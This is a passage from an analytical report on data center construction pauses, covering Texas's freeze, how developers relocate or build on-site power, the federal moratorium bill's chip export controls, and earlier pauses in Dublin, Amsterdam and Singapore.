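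The length of the freeze now depends on Gina Hinojosa, who won the November election for governor and promised to stop all data center approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect Texans. The session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027, and Republicans still control the state Senate, so she will need a deal with them. A freeze through the end of the session would last about eight months, or close to a year if it continued until new rules took effect.

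If Texas's 2028 openings were spread evenly over the year and all of them slipped by eight months, about 12 GW, nearly a fifth of the national total for 2028, would move into 2029. The actual delay should be smaller, because some projects already have permits and others have time to spare.

Other states may follow. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counted nine states where the governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause. Of the 158.6 GW of capacity planned in those states, Texas accounts for 88.4 GW, and Ohio and Georgia together account for more than 40 GW. The pledges apply to new construction, so the 56.7 GW already being built across the country is less likely to be paused.

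### The next county or another state

The simplest response to a local pause is to move a short distance. The AI Now Institute cites one such move, from Memphis to Mississippi, but nobody seems to know how common these moves are. Miklian did not follow blocked projects to their next sites, and developers often negotiate in secret, so a new proposal may have no visible link to the old one.

A pause in nine states would leave plenty of sites elsewhere. If the 158.6 GW planned in those nine states is 41 percent of the national total, about 228 GW is planned in other states, more than three times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028. Many of those proposals will fail, but companies need only a fraction of them.

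The delay depends on how ready the new site is. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to get from buying land to opening a data center. A developer who starts again on empty land could lose years, while a company that rents space in a building already under construction might lose only months. Good sites with power will also become scarcer and more expensive if many companies have to leave Texas at once.

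Places willing to host data centers may also become scarcer. Miklian could match 38 places with November ballot questions to their presidential results. The restrictive side won in all 38, including 29 that had voted Republican in 2024. Developers therefore can't count on finding support by moving from Democratic areas to Republican ones. Their usual threat to build elsewhere also has little force against residents who don't want a data center nearby.

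Some developers wait rather than move or give up. Miklian cites research on a planned Google data center in Luxembourg that stayed suspended for years while the company kept its options on the site.

### Building a power plant on site

A developer who can't get a grid connection can build a gas plant next to the data center. Developers could get around the Texas freeze this way in August, because it covered only grid connections. The state's permit freeze in September largely ended this option, because a gas plant needs an air permit. Oregon also extended its pause to air permits in October. Thomas notes that offices under a governor's control often issue these permits, so new governors could delay on-site plants without a new law.

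On-site power can replace one delay with another even where no pause is in force. In New Mexico, the developer STACK Infrastructure planned a campus for the software company Oracle that would run on two gas plants of its own. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced what happened next:

1. The applications put each plant's emissions just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.
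2. The officials received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months.
3. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the plans for turbines and proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.
4. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline. The state had refused to let it cross state land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route.

SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Local opposition slowed each stage even though there was no moratorium. But this is one unusually troubled project, and other on-site power plants have opened quickly, including xAI's turbines in Mississippi.

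### Moving abroad, and the bill's export controls

Developers have little reason to leave the United States over a pause in one county or state, but a national halt would give them more. The Carnegie Endowment's financial model compares the value of a 100 MW data center in ten countries, and the United States ranks second to the United Arab Emirates. With a one-year delay, the United States falls to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

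Moving would still take time. They estimate that a major project needs about 22 months from approval to operation in the Emirates and 24 in the United States, compared with 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. War is another obstacle in the Gulf. In their scenario for a long conflict, the Emirates drop to sixth place in their ranking. Some developers have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because Germany's grid is crowded. But *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) points out that some places abroad have moratoriums of their own.

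The federal moratorium bill would try to stop this movement by controlling the chips. Under Sanders's text, the Commerce Department would have to apply four tests to a shipment:

1. **Hardware:** Does it contain chips? The bill covers semiconductors and products that contain them, including computers, networking equipment and data storage.
2. **Use:** Is it for an AI data center, or for training or running AI models "at scale"?
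3. **Destination:** Does the country lack laws "comparable" to the ones on AI, jobs and data centers that would end the American moratorium?
4. **Movement:** Is someone exporting the hardware from the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a country?

If the answer to all four is yes, the department must block the shipment. The controls would start on the day the bill became law, when even the United States would not have the required laws, and probably no other country would either. Read literally, the bill would cut off both allies and rivals from American AI hardware.

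Such a ban could greatly slow construction abroad, because a data center is of no use to an AI company that can't get chips for it. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon, which are also American, supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The third test is weak because the bill doesn't define "comparable". Allies and chip companies would press the Commerce Department to accept much milder laws. A country could also qualify without pausing construction. If Canada passed comparable laws before Congress did, developers could build there with American chips while sites in the United States stood idle.

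The bill also controls where hardware goes but not who uses it. Nothing in the text stops an American company from renting computing power in a foreign data center, or a foreign company from renting it in an American one. Chips already abroad could keep running.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American AI data centers, so a chip can go from Taiwan to a third country without entering the United States. American officials already claim authority over some foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, but they would need other governments' help to track the chips. A buyer could also lie about what the chips were for. The controls would do little about chips from China's Huawei, whose share of the world total is small but growing.

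### If only the United States pauses

The United States had about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from a Japanese bank, gives the same figure and puts China's share at 15 percent. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling.

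The two figures for China measure different things. MUFG divides computing power by country, while Epoch AI counts the leading AI chips sold in recent years by who owns them. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71 percent of those chips.

The table gives a simple estimate of how long the American lead might last if US computing power stopped growing and China's did not. It uses two growth rates for China, one of about 3.3-fold a year, which matches the growth of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and a slower one.

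| American lead at the start | China grows 3.3-fold a year | China grows twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (75% against 15%) | 16 months | 28 months |
| 14 times (71% against 5%) | 27 months | 46 months |

China's falling share suggests that it has been growing more slowly than the world as a whole, so the slower rate may be more realistic. In every case, a one-year halt shrinks the lead without ending it. A pause on permits would preserve the lead for longer, because American companies would keep finishing the sites they had started. But a halt with no end date, like the one in the federal bill, could last long enough for China to catch up.

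Opponents think a pause by one country would be futile. The Washington Examiner's *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future* argues that construction would "simply shift" elsewhere and that China would keep building. Brookings reports that fear of ceding AI development to China is one reason the bill has gained little support in Congress, including among Democrats.

Supporters can draw the opposite conclusion from the same shares. A country with three-quarters of the world's AI computing power can do more than any other to slow the growth of that power, and a large lead gives it time to negotiate before a rival catches up. Export controls would give other governments a reason to pass similar laws, since they could get American chips by doing so.

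Supporters have the stronger case if the pause is short, and opponents if it is long. Even the case for a short pause depends on the export controls working, because otherwise American companies could build abroad. That would defeat the pause's purpose of slowing AI, and the US government would have less control over data centers in the Gulf than over those in Texas. It would not give China the lead, though, since the companies would still be American.

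### What a move does to each benefit

Suppose a county's pause blocks 1,000 MW of data centers. Developers move 600 MW to other counties on the same grid, move 200 MW to a distant region, and abandon the remaining 200 MW.

| Claimed benefit | Capacity that no longer causes the problem |
|---|---|
| Less strain on the county's water, land and quiet | 1,000 MW |
| Lower prices and less risk of shortages on the regional grid | 400 MW |
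| Slower growth of the world's AI computing power | 200 MW |

If construction moves elsewhere, a county that pauses it keeps the whole local benefit unless the new sites draw on the same river or their exhaust drifts across the county line. The move can reduce total harm if the new region has spare water and power, or increase it if the region has weaker pollution rules or relies on coal.

Generating power on site can reduce a data center's strain on the grid but not on its neighbors, and the on-site plant competes with other buyers for gas.

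Local moratoriums have so far delayed 2.3 GW of data centers, too little to change much beyond the towns themselves. Even if all of it were in the PJM region, it would be less than a third of the cut in forecast demand needed to bring capacity prices below the cap. The effect on AI is smaller still. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 GW of data centers in 2027. At that pace, builders add 2.3 GW in about two and a half weeks.

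## What earlier pauses in Ireland, Amsterdam and Singapore achieved

Amsterdam, Singapore and Dublin all restricted new data centers between 2019 and 2021, and all three later adopted stricter rules. The pauses did less to relieve the shortages that prompted them. In Ireland, data centers' electricity use nearly doubled in the four years after the regulator restricted new connections, because developers already had contracts for far more power than they were using. Amsterdam still ran out of grid capacity. While Singapore limited construction, a large data center industry grew just across the border in Malaysia.

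| | Dublin | Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Shortage of power and grid capacity | Pressure on land and the grid | Electricity use, emissions and scarce land |
| Legal form | Direction from the energy regulator | Planning freeze by two local councils | Government decision, without a new law |
| Dates | November 2021 to December 2025 | July 2019 to mid-2020 | 2019 to January 2022 |
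| What could continue | Existing contracts and earlier applications | Projects that already had permits | Existing and approved sites |
| What replaced it | A duty to bring new power supply | Permitted zones and efficiency limits | A competition for limited capacity |

### Why Ireland's data centers kept growing

EirGrid, which runs Ireland's transmission grid, had issued seven amber alerts about the electricity supply in 12 months, according to RTÉ's *No new data centres for the capital for the foreseeable future*. On November 23, 2021, the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), set new criteria for connecting data centers. One criterion was whether a site was in an area where the grid was short of capacity, according to the parliamentary record of the Oireachtas (2024). Grid companies could offer a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity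 system.

The CRU said that a moratorium was not appropriate, but just before Christmas EirGrid began telling companies that it would not connect new Dublin sites until at least 2028 (RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*). The head of IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investment, then intervened, and EirGrid agreed to consider Dublin applications case by case (Business Post's *Eirgrid U-turn on data centres after IDA chief intervenes*). The law firm William Fry still described the effect of the criteria as a de facto moratorium (*CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*).

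Applications already in the pipeline could go ahead, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EirGrid says no new applications for data centers in Dublin till 2028*. The table shows how data centers' electricity use changed, using figures from Ireland's statistics office, the CSO.

| Year | Data centers' use (GWh) | Increase from the year before (GWh) | Share of national use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | – | 5% |
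| 2020 | 3,030 | 540 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 | 23% |

From 2021 to 2025, data centers' electricity use in Ireland rose by 91 percent, and all other use rose by about 3 percent. Data centers accounted for roughly four-fifths of the growth in national demand while Dublin was supposedly closed to new ones.

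Existing contracts explain this. Ireland has 2 GW of contracted data centers, mostly around Dublin, according to EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026). They used 7,663 GWh in 2025, an average of about 875 MW, which is less than half of what they had reserved. They may never use their full reservation, because companies reserve enough for peak demand plus some spare, but they can still grow a lot without new contracts. The CRU has projected that existing contracts alone will take data centers' share of national demand to 31 percent by 2034, according to the law firm Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain*.

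A pause on new connections could not free capacity that companies had reserved but were not using. A rule that made them use it by a deadline or give it up might have freed some for other customers. Most American pauses also lack such a rule.

The restrictions did little to relieve pressure on the power supply either. In May 2026, EirGrid still reported recent problems with security of supply, which it linked to the delivery of new power plants. It also reported that data centers had suddenly cut their demand when the voltage changed, as they did in Northern Virginia. This is more dangerous in Ireland because the whole island's peak demand is only about 7.5 GW, and it has no alternating-current link to a larger grid that could absorb the sudden drop.

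### Ireland's replacement: bring your own power

The CRU published its final policy on December 12, 2025, four years after it imposed the restrictions. The requirements depend on how much grid capacity a developer requests, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to megawatts. The table is based on the law firm Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026).

| Capacity requested | New supply the developer must provide |
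|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | None |
| 1 to under 10 MVA | On-site generation equal to the full request |
| 10 MVA or more | On-site or nearby generation or storage equal to the full request, with its own connection and meter |

Data centers in the largest category can't start up until their power supply is ready. Like PJM, the CRU counts only part of each plant's capacity. If it counts 85 percent of a gas plant's capacity, a 100 MW data center needs about 118 MW of gas capacity (100 ÷ 0.85). These plants sell into the wholesale market, and EirGrid decides when the larger ones run, so they can supply homes during a shortage instead of sitting idle as backup.

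Data centers of 1 MVA or more must also match at least 80 percent of their annual electricity use with new renewable power generated in Ireland. They have six years from opening to comply. If they fail, EirGrid can reduce their grid capacity or end the connection agreement, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Storm in a DCCOPP*.

A 100 MW data center running at full power all year uses 876 GWh, so the rule requires about 701 GWh of new renewable electricity. Generating that would take about 267 MW of wind turbines if they produce 30 percent of their maximum output on average. Because the rule counts annual totals, the data center can still run on gas when the wind drops.

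Three environmental groups are challenging the policy in court, partly because it lets data centers rely on fossil fuels, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026). The CRU's lawyers deny that the regulator broke climate law and say its main role is to protect the security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). Developers can apply while the case continues, but at their own risk.

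The new policy addresses the original shortage better than the pause did. EirGrid does not expect data centers that comply to make the electricity supply less secure. But the policy has not reopened Dublin, where 97 percent of Irish data centers are, to new data centers. Every new generator adds to the surge of current that follows a short circuit, and in parts of Dublin the surge could already exceed what the circuit breakers can safely interrupt. EirGrid therefore can't connect the generators that the policy requires there until it builds more high-voltage lines.

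EirGrid sees room for 50 to 100 MW of data centers in each of the Galway, Limerick and Cork areas, or 150 to 300 MW in total. Developers have expressed interest in another 6 GW, at most 5 percent of which would fit. Because of other work at many of the substations that could serve new sites, EirGrid advises developers to assume those substations won't be available until the mid-2030s.

### The turn to gas

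Some companies sought connections to Ireland's gas network so they could run data centers on their own gas plants instead of the grid, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EirGrid warns Irish government mass exodus of data centers possible*. National policy opposes sites that run mainly on their own fossil-fuel plants without a grid connection, but the CRU's new policy sets no specific conditions for connecting data centers to the gas network.

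This has also raised concerns about a gas shortage. The CRU calculated that 17 planned data centers would need as much gas as six large power stations or 2.6 million homes, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). That is more homes than Ireland has. The CRU warned that it would be hard to find enough gas in extreme cold, when households also need the most heating. The new electricity policy could increase demand for gas further, since a gas plant is often the simplest way to comply.

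One proposed remedy was to charge data centers less for gas if they accepted interruptions to their supply, much as flexible data centers would cut their electricity use at peak times. Three weeks after that report, *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator* (Ní Aodha, 2026) said that the CRU had rejected the lower prices.

### Amsterdam wrote new rules within a year

In July 2019, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting plans for new data centers. The two councils used a Dutch planning tool called a preparatory decision, which freezes development for up to a year while officials write a new land-use plan. If they don't finish in time, the freeze lapses.

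The councils began allowing new data centers again in mid-2020, but only in certain zones and with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 or better. PUE is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use, so at 1.2, cooling and other equipment add 20 percent. A site with 50 MW of computers draws 75 MW at a PUE of 1.5 and 60 MW at 1.2. If the owner then adds 25 percent more computers, the site draws 75 MW again.

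The zones protected land better than the efficiency limit protected the grid. The councils could decide where data centers went but could not build transmission lines, and demand from homes, vehicles and industry was also growing. By 2026, Amsterdam had again paused new projects because the grid had too little capacity, according to Song and colleagues. They put the wait from planning to connection at ten years, the same as in Tokyo and longer than in the other cities they compared. The national grid operator had also stopped accepting new applications from large customers.

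The Dutch government added its own restrictions after a dispute over a very large data center that Meta planned in the town of Zeewolde. In February 2022 it temporarily halted the largest projects, and it now confines new sites with 70 MW or more of computing equipment to a few locations in the north. This keeps the largest campuses off most Dutch farmland. It does little for Amsterdam, because developers there can build several sites below 70 MW, which can use up a substation's capacity as easily as one large site.

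### Singapore rationed new capacity, and Johor grew

Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Data centers used about 7 percent of the country's electricity in 2020, nearly all of it generated from imported gas, and the island has little land to spare. Because the government controls most of the land as well as energy policy, it didn't need a new law to impose the pause.

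Singapore ended its pause in January 2022 but made companies compete for a small amount of capacity by showing that their sites would be efficient and bring economic benefits. The first round required a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or better, and in 2023 the government awarded about 80 MW to four applicants. In 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 MW more. Philip Lee describes the current system as open only to highly efficient, low-emission sites.

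Singapore is the clearest case of a pause that led to lasting control. It has about 1,000 MW of data centers in operation and 237 MW planned, according to Song and colleagues, so growth now happens at roughly the pace the government chooses. One drawback was that companies built elsewhere.

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had almost no large data centers in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,000 MW built, under construction or promised. It offered cheap land and power, and it was close enough to serve customers in Singapore without a noticeable delay. Malaysia generates a much larger share of its electricity from coal than Singapore does, so a data center that moved there would probably cause more greenhouse gas emissions. Johor has since turned down some projects because of pressure on water and power supplies.

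The pause can't explain all of Johor's growth. Most of it came after Singapore reopened, when demand for AI was surging worldwide. Singapore might not have managed to add another 1,000 MW under any policy, since that would have doubled the island's data center capacity. Continued rationing probably sent more business to Johor than the three-year halt did.

### What made the difference

Amsterdam had both a deadline and a specific task, and it wrote its rules fastest. Singapore took about three years to reopen. Ireland's 2021 direction set criteria for grid companies to judge applications but no date for replacing them, and the final policy took four years. But the deadline may not fully explain Amsterdam's speed, because writing a zoning plan is easier than redesigning how a country connects its largest electricity customers. New York's current pause has a specific task, a state review, but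 no firm deadline.

Control over the grid mattered more to the quality of the rules. Ireland's regulator could require developers to provide new power plants because it sets the terms for connecting to the grid. Amsterdam's councils could only choose sites and set efficiency standards, and the power shortage stopped construction again a few years later. Most American towns and counties have powers like those of Amsterdam's councils. A state utility regulator is closer to Ireland's, although in much of the country the regional grid extends beyond the state's borders.

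Ireland also shows that authority over new connections is not enough when companies have already reserved a lot of power. Singapore avoided much of that problem by deciding in advance how much new capacity to release.

### The missing comparison

Because nobody can observe what Dublin, Amsterdam or Singapore would have looked like without a pause, other cities serve as a rough comparison. The table shows how much capacity developers plan to add in each place, using Song and colleagues' figures.

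| City | Operating (MW) | Planned (MW) | Planned as a share of operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,000 | 237 | 24% |
| Amsterdam | 850 | 250 | 29% |
| Dublin | 1,260 | 695 | 55% |
| London | 1,290 | 1,300 | 101% |
| Tokyo | 1,200 | 1,705 | 142% |
| Frankfurt | 800 | 1,228 | 154% |

The three cities that imposed pauses have the smallest pipelines. The other cities and regions that Song and colleagues list, including Sydney, Mumbai and Virginia, plan to at least double their capacity. That suggests the restrictions held back local construction. A crowded grid could cause both a pause and a small pipeline, but Tokyo has the same ten-year wait for grid power as Amsterdam and nearly seven times as much planned capacity. However, planned capacity may not be built, and the figures can't separate the effects of the original pauses from those of the rules that followed.

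Ireland's electricity figures are harder to interpret because the estimated saving depends on how fast data centers' use would have grown without the restrictions. Growth in their use slowed after 2023, about when data centers blocked in late 2021 might otherwise have opened. If use had kept rising by 1,261 GWh a year, as it did in 2022, it would have reached 9,056 GWh in 2025, about 1,400 GWh above the actual figure. That would mean the restrictions saved about 4 percent of national electricity use. If use had risen by 761 GWh a year after 2022, the average increase in 2020 and 2021, it would have reached 7,556 GWh, slightly below the actual figure, and the restrictions would have saved nothing.

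A fall in Dublin's planned capacity can't by itself show how much data center construction fell worldwide. A convincing test would compare Dublin with a similar city that had the same stock of unused contracts but no restrictions. It would also track whether the blocked companies built elsewhere, such as in Frankfurt or Johor, or not at all.

The three cases offer even less evidence about slowing AI. Most of their data centers were built for ordinary internet services. Together the three cities have only about 3.1 GW in operation, a small fraction of what SemiAnalysis expects the world to add in 2027.
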